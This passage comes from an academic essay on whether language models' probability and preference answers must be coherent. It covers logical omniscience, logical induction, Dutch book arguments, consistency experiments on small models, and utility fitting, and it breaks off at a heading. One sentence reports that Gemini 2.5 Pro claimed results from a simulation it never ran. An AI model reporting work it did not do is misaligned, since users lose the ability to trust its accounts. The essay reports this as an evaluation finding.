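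Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives it from the rule behind the Consequence check, that a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Every claim implies every necessary truth. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a coherent forecaster must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

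The evaluator's choice of admissible outcomes can greatly change a score. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1 to each of the ten possible digits. If the evaluator treats all ten as admissible, Andrews and Sarkar's score is 0. An evaluator who computes the digit and lists only the true outcome can buy the winning $1 ticket for $0.10, and the score becomes 0.9. That is far worse than the 0.199 average of the worst model in Andrews and Sarkar's study, even though 0.1 for each digit is the most sensible answer anyone could give without doing the calculation.

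The requirement also covers theorems that nobody has proved yet. Fermat's last theorem, for example, had no proof until 1994. A mathematician who gave it a probability of 0.95 in 1993 would have seemed reasonable, but the probability axioms already required 1.

Ian Hacking objected to logical omniscience in 1967. He held that people have to respect a logical relation between claims only once they know it holds. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can take money from someone who hasn't, but so can a bookmaker who already knows the result of a horse race. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) credits Ellery Eells with the similar point that de Finetti's bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other person doesn't.

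The accuracy argument has the same weakness. In that argument, incoherence is a fault because forecasters could find a more accurate set of probabilities without learning anything new. The forecaster who gives 0.1 to every digit would be more accurate giving 1 to the right digit and 0 to the others, but has to compute the digit to know which one is right.

Some philosophers keep the requirement and question the evidence against it. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* points out that "credence" is a theoretical term. We observe people saying, for instance, that they are more confident that the twelfth digit of π is above 3 than that it is below. Whether such reports show a credence short of certainty in a necessary truth depends on the theory of credence. Evaluators of language models can't use this defence, because they take a model's credence to be the probability that it states or that they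 read off its outputs.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that Hacking's rule doesn't settle what to believe before anyone has proved the relevant relations. Someone could be almost sure, for no reason, that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 9 without violating any relation they know about, but most of us would distrust their reasoning.

### The cost of checking

An evaluator might instead demand certainty only in the truths of propositional logic, as some versions of the axioms do. This avoids the problem with the digit of π, but even propositional logic can take too long to apply. Dragonevskiy cites results from 1988 and 1991 showing that deciding whether a set of probabilities is fully coherent is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For example, if a forecaster gives probability 1 to each of many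 compound claims, checking for coherence means determining whether they can all be true at once, which was the first problem proved to be NP-complete.

Computers can still solve Andrews and Sarkar's linear program quickly, because their table of outcomes is small. Andrews notes that the time depends on the number of events and outcomes. Sixty unrelated yes-or-no claims have more than a quintillion joint outcomes. The evaluator is therefore limited by computing power in much the same way as the model, and can't promise to catch every incoherence in a large set of answers.

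### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues ask for something weaker than full coherence. They imagine a reasoner who publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language and revises the prices each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A slow "deductive process", such as a community of mathematicians submitting computer-checked proofs, adds to a list of theorems. Traders buy or sell at the published prices, but each must work out the orders for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Computer scientists call this polynomial time and usually count such procedures as efficient.

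On any given day, many assignments of truth and falsity are compatible with the theorems so far, and a trader's holdings have a different value under each. Write Tᵢ for the trades on day i, Dₙ for the theorems known by day n, and W for an assignment. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is compatible with Dₙ }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader's possible losses are limited and the possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a reasoner whom no efficient trader can exploit.

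Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 100. On day 99, the trader has spent $49.50 and could still lose all of it. From day 100 on, every remaining assignment makes the sentence true, so the trader gains $0.50 on each share and its total profit keeps growing.

Under de Finetti's definition, a single sure profit against a reasoner proves it incoherent. A logical inductor, however, can incur repeated sure losses, as long as no efficient trader's gains grow without limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general idea as considering only Dutch books that depend on quick computations.

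Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm takes a list of all efficient traders and merges them into one, giving each a budget and giving later traders less weight. On day n, it searches for prices at which the merged trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars however things turn out. The merged trader's total gain never exceeds $1, so no trader in the mixture can exploit the prices. Orders must change gradually as prices change, or the search could fail. For instance, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below $0.50. If traders bought it at every price below $0.50 and sold it at every other price, no price would balance their orders.

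This criterion implies that the prices converge and that the limiting prices are fully coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. The prices also reflect some patterns long before the proofs are found. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. For large n, a logical inductor's three prices for the program's nth output sum to about 1 by day n, even if running the program would take a million years. And if the digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to give about 10% to the claim that the nth digit is a 7.

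These guarantees don't apply to any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that someone could set every price to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, and still have a logical inductor. An evaluator therefore can't use even a million absurd answers to show that a model violates the criterion, because some logical inductor begins with exactly those answers as its prices. In general, no one can compute how long a provable sentence will take to reach a high price. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend logical inductors for practical use.

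In an ordinary consistency check, the evaluator supplies the rule that the three outputs cover every possibility. A logical inductor learns such rules from the theorems it is given, so the evaluator has less to supply in advance. But the truth assignments used to value trades must treat "and", "or" and "not" classically from the first day. One of the sample traders in "Logical Induction" profits whenever a sentence and its double negation have different prices. Intuitionists, who deny that "not not-P" always implies P, would say that this profit isn't guaranteed.

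### A ladder of traders

Dragonevskiy applies the idea of limited traders to finite sets of answers so that an evaluator can use it. The evaluator chooses a set of question formats and an inference system, which is a list of rules that connect claims. A trader of class k can combine bets on at most k claims connected by one of the rules. If no trader in the class can guarantee a profit above ε per unit of total stake, the model "understands" the vocabulary of those claims to degree (k, ε).

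A trader of a higher class can do everything a lower one can, so the guaranteed profit never falls as k increases. In the earlier example of three rival candidates with a 50% chance each, traders limited to two claims have no guaranteed profit, but a trader who can bet on all three is guaranteed 0.167. For any fixed k, the check remains manageable. A hundred claims contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, but they can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ joint outcomes.

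"Understands" is a strong word for passing this test, since by the definition a model that answers 0.5 to every question understands all its words at the level of pairs. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that coherence is not sufficient for knowledge, and uses "understanding" only for the part of understanding that consists of drawing the right inferences.

### Two authors who disagree

A theorem in the same paper may explain why language models contradict themselves across formats. Developers first train a model to predict text, which rewards it for giving each continuation its probability in the training data. Suppose the data contain 500 texts by an author who always asserts P and 500 by an author who always denies it. The first author writes 350 texts formally and 150 casually, and the second does the reverse. Of the 500 formal texts, 350 assert P, so the best prediction gives an assertion of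 P a probability of 0.7 after a formal opening, but only 0.3 after a casual one.

Both authors are consistent, and within either style the model's probabilities for P and not-P sum to 1. But a trader can sell a share in P at the formal price of $0.70, buy one at the casual price of $0.30, and keep $0.40 whether or not P is true. More text of the same kind, or a larger model, would only bring the predictions closer to 0.7 and 0.3.

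In general, if the two prices are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, Dragonevskiy gives the guaranteed profit as ρ. That is the profit from one whole share each way, a total stake of 2. The paper's definition and the score that Andrews proposes both cap the total stake at 1, so the comparable profit is ρ/2, or 0.2 in this example. The experiments do divide ρ by 2. The distance interpretation of the score also gives 0.2, since the nearest single credence for both styles is 0.5, which is 0.2 from each price.

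Style is evidence about who is writing, so a model that takes it into account is predicting the text correctly. Dragonevskiy agrees, and attributes the fault to a mismatch between the training task and the model's later use. A user's casual style is not evidence against P. This argument depends on someone declaring that a question is the same in both styles. It also concerns a model trained only to predict text. Developers train chat models further, and the theorem does not cover the effect of that training.

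### Experiments on small models

Dragonevskiy tested four small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on claims about fictional objects and about real mountains, rivers, people and capitals. Two of the question formats were usable, one in Russian with yes-or-no answers and one in English with true-or-false answers. The table shows guaranteed profits per unit of total stake.

| Measure | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | SmolLM3, 3 billion |
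|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, median | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Negation in Russian, median | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Negation in English, median | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Same claim in both formats, mean | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |

The main test pooled negation with paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance that there would be too little incoherence to pursue if every model's median was below 0.05, and all of them were. The other rows come from a later search for the remaining incoherence, so they are weaker evidence.

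The profit of "up to 0.15" in the paper's summary is the smallest model's average across formats, and some medians were much higher. The largest model's median profit on negation and paraphrase was close to zero for questions about capitals, but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. A bet on two answers can't guarantee more than 0.5, so the model contradicted itself almost completely on half of the river bets.

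Some apparent contradictions came from the measurement. In the first run, one answer option began with the same text fragment as the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers. Dragonevskiy discarded that run.

In the experiments described earlier, the smallest model was trained with a penalty equal to the profit on an adversary's best pair of bets. Two of the first four runs collapsed, and adding a penalty for inaccurate answers mostly prevented this. Over ten runs with both penalties, the average profit across formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 for models trained only on the facts. With the accuracy penalty alone it was 0.137, so the improvement came from the penalty on the adversary's profit.

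According to the ladder, training against pairs of bets should not have improved coherence on patterns that involve three claims. Coherence on conjunction stayed about the same, as expected. But coherence on transitivity (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C) improved, with the profit falling from 0.0036 in the untrained model to 0.0015. Dragonevskiy suggests that the benefit depends more on the trained words than on the logical pattern.

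The 7-billion-parameter model's near-zero profits are partly due to the overconfidence mentioned earlier. On each pattern, about nine in ten of its answers were either 95% or higher, or 5% or lower. SmolLM3 was confident mainly about real things and less sure about fictional ones, so size alone may not explain the overconfidence. When Dragonevskiy applied the adversarial training to the larger model, one run in four collapsed, but adjusting the penalties prevented this in four further runs.

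### Stated constraints are still chosen

Both proposals make their rules explicit by specifying a logic and a limit on the traders. Each then makes a conditional claim about how much a trader within that limit can guarantee under those rules. A logician who rejects the rules can still accept that claim, just as someone who never plays chess can agree that a move is illegal.

The disagreement returns when somebody uses the score to criticise a model. A model that follows Kleene's logic might give 0.3 to "Patchy is red" and 0.3 to "Patchy is not red". The guaranteed profit is 0.2 under classical rules, which by Dragonevskiy's definition implies that the model has a poor grasp of "not", but it is 0 under Kleene's rules. The definition works equally well with either set of rules, so it can't be a reason to prefer one.

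In one of Dragonevskiy's experiments, a small network learned to favor genuine bets over decoys, but the evaluator had still made this choice. The network, acting as the trader, had to divide its budget between four genuine sets of bets and four decoys based on false logical relations. It wasn't told which were which, but it learned from its profits to put about 75% of its budget on the genuine ones. The experimenter calculated those profits from a list of admissible outcomes, so the rule the network learned was already built into the payouts.

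To justify their criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted in a good reasoner who isn't logically omniscient. They designed the criterion to secure two of these and found that ten more followed, which they take as evidence that it captures part of good reasoning. They had to abandon another property, that confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as someone checks more of its instances, because no computable method can combine this with coherence in the limit. Like Christensen's defence of the probability axioms, this defence appeals to fit with other judgements, and a coherentist could accept it.

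### Requirements that nobody can meet

A critic could say that anyone who weakens the norm concedes that reason never required full coherence. If nobody is obliged to do the impossible, nobody has to be certain of every theorem. The Dutch book argument seems to show that everyone must be certain of every theorem, so it must contain a mistake.

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, allows exceptions even to the rule against inconsistent beliefs. People who discover that their beliefs conflict may see no easy repair or lack the time to find one. Harman thinks they should sometimes live with the contradiction and try to isolate it. The paraconsistent program that Allen and colleagues built does much the same with errors in its database of medicines.

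Defenders of full coherence can reply that it is an ideal, and that falling short of an ideal need not be anyone's fault. Nobody can play perfect chess, but the rules still determine whether each position is a win, loss or draw under perfect play, and an engine that gets this wrong has made an error. However, a forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain also falls short of an ideal, that of knowing what will happen, and few people would call that forecaster irrational. Defenders have to explain why ignorance about a digit of π is a failure of reason when ignorance about the weather isn't. One difference is that thinking alone could settle the digit. But no actual thinker could finish the calculation for a digit far enough along, and it is hard to see why failing to do so should count against anyone's rationality.

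The most plausible view is that reason requires only as much coherence as the reasoner could achieve, but nobody has worked out exactly how much that is. In a 1991 passage quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald wrote that revising the axioms for limited agents without exposing them to a charge of incoherence was an open philosophical problem. Logical induction solves this only for the long run. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023) extends a similar approach to decisions. Its agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the high rewards they promise. This requirement also doesn't settle what the agent should do on any given day.

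Limited computing power is a poor excuse for failing the negation check, because it takes almost no calculation to see that 0.6 and 0.6 don't sum to 1. A model that gives the two answers in separate sessions can't compare them, but Dragonevskiy's trained models still gave nearly consistent answers when asked about a claim and its negation separately.

An evaluator can therefore accept that no reasoner is required to do the impossible and still enforce the simple checks. But the Dutch book argument no longer supports every implication of the axioms. If it applies only to relations that the reasoner could have detected, the evaluator has to judge for each constraint whether a given model could have detected it. That judgement depends on evidence about the model, and a more capable model might be held to a constraint that an earlier one could not have detected.

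## Which answers must agree across wordings, roles and times

Two people can disagree about an election, one giving the Democrats a 60% chance of winning and the other giving the Republicans 60%, without either being incoherent. A bettor who knew them both could make a certain profit by trading with each, but the probability axioms apply only to one person's credences at one time. Evaluators of language models usually compare answers from separate sessions, and often from differently worded questions. Before they call a mismatch incoherent, they have to decide that the questions mean the same thing and that a single believer gave both answers. They may also have to decide whether a language model is a believer at all.

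### Irrational or outside the norms

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether a language model that contradicts itself is "irrational", like a person with contradictory beliefs, or "arational", like a toaster, to which norms of rationality don't apply. They count a system as rational only if its behaviour comes from states that represent the world, such as beliefs, and those states are as they should be. They set aside the looser sense in which any system that works properly is rational.

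Hofweber and colleagues grant that language models represent the world and ask whether any of the representations are beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake. When developers first train a language model to predict text, its internal states only have to help it match the training text, and a false but simple representation of the world would do no harm if it improved the predictions. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training has no beliefs, however detailed its representation of the world, and is therefore arational.

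Most chatbots are trained further using people's ratings of their answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthfulness, the model's internal states acquire the function of being true and can become beliefs. Training the model on text chosen for its truth, or connecting it to a camera, might have the same effect. They acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise, so truth may be more a frequent side effect of pleasing people than a standard for the model's states.

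Whether a model ought to be coherent also depends on whether it aims at truth or at reproducing its training text. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a model that learns it faithfully will too. Hofweber and colleagues argue that people should be coherent because the world they learn from contains no contradictions, and that a model that aims at truth should be coherent for the same reason. This argument treats the law of contradiction as a fact about the world, which Priest and others who believe some statements are both true and false would deny. For credences, Hofweber and colleagues rely on the accuracy argument, which uses squared error and a classical list of outcomes. They give a reason why the evaluator's constraints apply to some models, but that reason depends on the same logic and much the same theory of probability as the constraints.

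A failed check is hard to interpret even if the norms apply. A chatbot that gives inconsistent answers may have fallen short of the truth, or it may have matched contradictory training text. To tell these apart, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on data with a known amount of inconsistency. In a companion study, they found that a model's probabilities tracked the inconsistency in its data. They take this as a sign that rational norms have some effect on models, but a model that merely reproduced its data would presumably show the same pattern.

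*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models trained only to predict text and found that the larger and more capable ones revised their credences more coherently. By Hofweber and colleagues' argument, those models have no obligation to be coherent. The finding doesn't refute them, because a system can be coherent without being obliged to be, as a pocket calculator is, but it means that a good score is no evidence that the norms apply. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024), argues that the probabilistic predictions of any next-word predictor are guaranteed to be incoherent. If he is right, such models can't be fully coherent, and it is harder to count their incoherence as a fault.

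### Reading a credence off a model

A language model's output probabilities are about which word comes next, while a credence is about whether a claim is true. To connect them, Hofweber and colleagues look at how the model would continue after the question "Is it the case that P?" They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "indeed", and do the same for all the ways of dissenting. Then

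credence in P = assent / (assent + dissent)

Suppose a model is asked whether there will be a recession next year, and it gives 42% to assenting replies, 18% to dissenting ones and 40% to replies such as "I can't predict that". Its credence is 0.42/0.60, or 0.7. If it is then asked whether there will be *no* recession and gives 20% each to assent and dissent, its credence in that is 0.5, and the two credences sum to 1.2. The definition allows this. Hofweber and colleagues hold that rationality requires dissent from P to agree with assent to not-P, but they don't make that agreement part of the definition of credence. If they had defined the credence in not-P as the share of dissent from P, every model would pass the negation check automatically.

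On this account, a model that tends to say "yes" to everything would have credences above 0.5 in both P and not-P, and one might doubt that this habit reflects a belief. The account also can't be used to detect lying, because it treats whatever the model would answer as what the model believes.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raise a broader doubt about whether models have credences. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally and don't only want useful probabilities, because many of them want models to be honest about their own confidence and know that a model could get its probabilities right just by imitating a well-calibrated person. But the evidence that models have credences is inconclusive. A separate network can predict from a model's internal states, better than chance, which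 statements are true, but those states could carry information about truth without representing degrees of confidence.

Even if models have credences, Keeling and Street doubt that current methods measure them. A model's stated confidence is a random draw from several figures it might have given. The spread of its answers over many draws depends on a setting called temperature, which the user controls. The model computes a score xₖ for each possible next word, and converts the scores into probabilities by

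pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

where T is the temperature. Lowering T makes likely words likelier and unlikely words rarer.

The sampling temperature, T, can determine whether a model passes a consistency check. Suppose a model is asked whether each of three candidates will win, when exactly one of them will. At T = 1, it gives "yes" a probability of 1/3 and "no" 2/3 for each candidate, so the "yes" probabilities, read as credences, sum to 1. At T = 0.5, the same model gives each "yes" a probability of 0.2. The sum falls to 0.6, which gives a bettor a guaranteed profit of 0.13 per unit of stake. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice, but they still see no established mechanism that would make the resulting answers track credences.

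*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) asks models for decisions as well as probabilities, such as the probability that a patient has a disease and a choice to diagnose it, rule it out or abstain. It tests whether any rational agent with those probabilities could make those choices. Suppose a model gives one patient a 20% chance of having the disease and diagnoses it, then gives another a 60% chance and rules it out, although each kind of error would do the same harm in both cases. No rational doctor with those credences would make both choices. According to Andrews, the study found that models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their choices. With this method, the evaluator doesn't have to determine what a model really believes, but does have to defend rules for rational choice as well as rules for credence.

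### Two descriptions of one event

Filbry and colleagues tested three models on questions about future events, with ten scenarios for each of three rules. Extensionality requires two wordings of the same question to get the same probability. Monotonicity requires probabilities to fall or stay equal across six thresholds, each harder to reach than the last. Normalisation is the negation rule. The table shows one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures for each rule, from questions asked in separate chats.

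| Rule | First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensionality | At least 1,000 deaths in conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 | 3% | Death toll reaches four figures | 10% |
| Monotonicity | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 60% | At least 75% | 80% |
| Normalisation | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | 35% | China does not | 88% |

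In separate chats, nearly every model violated each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the earlier questions and answers stayed in the chat, Gemini's violations fell to 10% of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma 4, a smaller open model, failed only one. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a set of opinions that persists between chats. Within a single chat, a model can also pass the extensionality test by repeating its previous number, without forming an opinion about the event.

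The failure rates don't show how serious the failures were, because Filbry and colleagues count any deviation. Answers of 0.50 and 0.51 violate extensionality, and a monotonicity series fails if any of its 15 pairs of answers is out of order. Some of the paired questions also aren't related in the way the test requires. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so a careful forecaster might give the same answers as Qwen 2.5, 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down". Likewise, if Elon Musk resigns as Tesla's chief executive, he hasn't been removed and he no longer holds the job, so both supposed complements are false.

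A person can reasonably give different credences to two descriptions of the same event. In early 1859, few people knew that the novelist George Eliot was Marian Evans. An admirer of *Adam Bede* might have given an 80% chance to "George Eliot will publish a novel in 1860" and 10% to "Marian Evans will publish a novel in 1860". A bookseller who knew the secret could have sold the admirer a ticket paying $1 if the first claim came true for $0.80, bought a matching ticket on the second from the admirer for $0.10, and kept $0.70 whatever happened. Both answers were still sensible given what the admirer knew. Philosophers associate such cases with Gottlob Frege, who pointed out that someone can learn something from "the morning star is the evening star", although both names refer to Venus.

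If credences attach to events, the admirer has two different credences in the same event and is incoherent. If they attach to events *as someone thinks of them*, the admirer has credences in two different things, and the probability axioms don't require those credences to match. On Mahtani's account of Dutch books, the admirer isn't incoherent, because the bookseller could lose money under an interpretation where the names belong to two different women.

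An evaluator can allow for this with a weaker rule. If someone's credences in two claims differ by d, their credence that exactly one of the claims is true must be at least d. The admirer has to be at least 70% confident that exactly one of the two claims about 1860 will come true, which is reasonable for someone who thinks they concern different people. Gemini would need a credence of at least 7% that the death toll will reach either 1,000 or four figures but not both. Anyone who understands the words can see that this is impossible, so the Frege-style defence doesn't excuse that answer. The weaker rule still relies on the probability axioms, but it doesn't require the model's answers to reflect every identity the evaluator knows.

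### Roles and believers

Andrews recommends giving a model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role. He says it isn't clear that probabilities should agree across roles, but he counts inconsistencies between wordings within a role as real violations. The evaluator therefore has to distinguish a change of role from a change of wording.

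Suppose a model gives these probabilities about whether a small company will make a profit by 2028.

| Role in the prompt | Profit | No profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical investor | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Founder's adviser | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Each row sums to 1, so an evaluator who tests each role separately finds no guaranteed profit. An evaluator who treats all four answers as one forecaster's opinions finds a guaranteed profit of 0.15, made by buying a bet on profit at the investor's price and selling it at the adviser's. The two evaluators use the same answers and axioms, and differ only on whether the answers all belong to one forecaster.

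The case for judging each role's answers separately is strongest when the role changes the question. A user who tells a model to play a sceptical investor may want to know what such a person would think, and the model can answer correctly without holding that opinion. If a user merely mentions being a nurse, the model should still give the same chance of rain tomorrow. Many prompts fall between these two cases. A bank that tells a model to act as a cautious risk officer probably wants a real forecast, but it has also asked for one that leans towards caution. Filbry and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving the model the same role in every chat, that of an expert predictor of future events, so a difference in roles can't explain the violations they found.

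Philosophers disagree about which part of an AI system would have the beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares views that locate a mind in a single conversation with views that locate it in the model or in a persona, a stable character the model can reproduce in other conversations. The choice of view determines which comparisons can reveal incoherence.

| Who holds the beliefs | Answers in one chat | Same persona, separate chats | Different personas |
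|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Can conflict | Cannot conflict | Cannot conflict |
| A persona | Can conflict | Can conflict | Cannot conflict |
| The model | Can conflict | Can conflict | Can conflict |

If each conversation has its own believer, Filbry and colleagues' separate chats are like interviews with different people, so disagreement between chats isn't inconsistency, and Gemma has one failure in 30. On the other two views, most of the failures count.

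An evaluator can't easily decide where the believer is before measuring coherence, because philosophers use coherence to make that decision. According to *Where is the Mind?*, David Chalmers, as well as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, rejected the view that the model itself has the mind, on the grounds that models behave so incoherently across contexts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) includes coherence among the conditions that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like. So if a model's answers conflict badly enough, they may not express a single set of beliefs, in which case there is no believer to call irrational. A modest number of conflicts in an otherwise coherent system is better evidence of irrationality than complete disorder.

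### Changes over time

Conditionalisation is the rule that when people learn E and nothing else, their new credence in a claim should equal their earlier credence in that claim given E. David Lewis and Paul Teller supported it with a Dutch book argument in which the bets are made at different times. The numbers in the following case come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

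An economist gives a 20% chance to a rise in interest rates, and a 50% chance to a recession if rates rise. But she plans to raise her credence in a recession to 60% if rates do rise. A bookmaker who knows this trades with her at prices she considers fair:

- Before the decision, he sells her a ticket that pays $0.10 if rates rise, for $0.02.
- Also before the decision, he buys from her, for $0.50, a bet that pays $1 if there is a recession. They cancel this bet if rates don't rise.
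- If rates rise, he sells her a ticket that pays $1 if there is a recession, for $0.60.

| What happens | Ticket on rates | Conditional bet | Later ticket | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates don't rise | −$0.02 | Cancelled | Not sold | −$0.02 |
| Rates rise, recession | +$0.08 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 | −$0.02 |
| Rates rise, no recession | +$0.08 | +$0.50 | −$0.60 | −$0.02 |

Her loss is the gap between her planned and conditional credences (0.1) multiplied by her credence that rates will rise (0.2). If she had planned to move to 40%, the bookmaker could have reversed the bets.

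The bettor needs to know the economist's plan in advance. If she had no plan and reconsidered only after the rise, he couldn't have known which side of the first two bets to take. The argument therefore counts only against a plan to depart from one's own conditional credences, not against every change of mind. The economist may realise after the rise that she had overlooked how much debt companies hold, and sticking to 50% would then preserve her mistake. A bettor could also exploit two colleagues who gave 50% and 60% by trading with both, yet we wouldn't blame either of them for disagreeing with the other. It isn't obvious why someone should have to agree with her past self.

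The argument also seems to prove too much. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, notes that Dutch books over time also appear to support a principle called Reflection, which roughly requires people to trust the credences they expect to have later. Reflection has many counterexamples. Someone who knows that after four drinks they will be 90% sure they can drive safely should not be 90% sure of it now, even though a bookmaker could exploit the predictable change. Briggs proposed a test for separating convincing arguments of this kind from misleading ones, and Mahtani later questioned the test.

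The argument for conditionalisation also assumes that the economist learns only whether rates have risen. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, stresses that the underlying theorems need substantial assumptions about what evidence might arrive. A prompt to a language model seldom conveys a single fact, so a model that gives a 50% chance of recession "if rates rise" and then 60% after reading a report that they have risen may be reacting to the rest of the report.

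Hofweber and colleagues think that norms of updating don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for one. When developers retrain or edit a model, they change it from outside, and the model isn't responding to reasons. On this view, a new version that contradicts an old one violates no norm of updating. But a model's answers also change within a conversation, while its parameters stay fixed. People get much of their evidence from what others tell them, so it seems natural to count a statement in the prompt as evidence for the model.

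Filbry and colleagues measured this kind of updating. In one task, they invented proteins and told the model how likely each experimental result was for each protein. In an example with four equally likely proteins, one measurement should have raised the leading candidate's probability to 0.967. Gemma 4 answered 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. In a harder version that requires computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from a simulation it had never run and gave 0.847 for a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. When it could run code, it gave 0.266.

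The problem in this test states every probability required, so it has a correct answer, and the evaluator doesn't need a Dutch book argument to justify the test. The researchers' other task, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, depends more on conditionalisation. In that task, they compare the model's credences with what Bayes' rule implies from the model's own estimates of how likely each answer would be for each animal. Models that didn't reason first departed far from this standard, and in both tasks they ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than an exact Bayesian player. This shortfall is a good reason to want Bayesian updating in these tasks, whether or not other ways of updating are irrational.

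### What a score measures without a believer

If language models are arational, a consistency check on one works like a check on a bathroom scale. A scale that shows 70 kilograms and then 75 a minute later isn't irrational, but its owner can conclude that at least one reading was off by 2.5 kilograms or more, because the owner believes that nobody gains five kilograms in a minute. Similarly, a model's consistency score measures how far users can rely on its answers, and the constraint is something the evaluator believes. The charge that consistency-based evaluation has hidden foundations must then be about the evaluator's beliefs, because the model has none to justify.

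*The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) recommends the pragmatic methods that social scientists developed for interpreting strange behaviour in other cultures, including for deciding when it is no longer useful to explain behaviour by reasons. An evaluator who takes this approach can leave open whether the model has beliefs and ask what people use it for, which affects which answers must agree. Someone who bets on the death toll in a conflict needs the same probability from both wordings of the question, even if a believer could be excused for giving two different ones. A bank that asks one model to approve loans as a risk officer and price them as a sales adviser can lose money if the answers differ, whether they come from one persona or two. But people who replace last year's model usually want better forecasts, so they have little reason to penalise the new model for disagreeing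 with the old one. They also have no reason to treat a difference between 0.50 and 0.51 as a failure, unless they are trading on very small margins.

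## Tests of transitive and complete preferences

Evaluators can eventually check most forecasts against what happened, but they usually have no outcome that shows whether a preference was correct. If a model would rather receive a kayak than a horse, an evaluator may have little to check except whether that choice is consistent with the model's other choices. Most tests of this consistency rely on two rules. Transitivity requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Completeness requires a preference between any two options that are not exactly equal in value. If someone's preferences over a finite list of options satisfy both rules, we can give each option a number, called its utility, so that preferred options always have higher numbers.

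### Forced choices and fitted utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this link to argue that language models have coherent values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the two options to cancel any bias towards one letter.

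Because the answers varied, they fitted a statistical model in which each option's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the chance is Φ(1), or 84%. The means are ordinary numbers, so the fitted model always ranks the options transitively, whatever the answers were like. The real test is how well it predicts choices that the researchers kept out of the fitting.

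These predictions improved as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled sets of three options and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The share of sets with cycles fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices on average.

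To test completeness, Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively each model chose, and larger models were more decisive. They counted a model as indifferent when it gave the same letter after the two options were swapped. GPT-4o, for instance, always answered "A" when the options were $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. This is reasonable evidence that models repeat a letter when a choice is hard. But a model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot report that it finds two options incomparable, which is different from finding them equally good.

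### Value ladders

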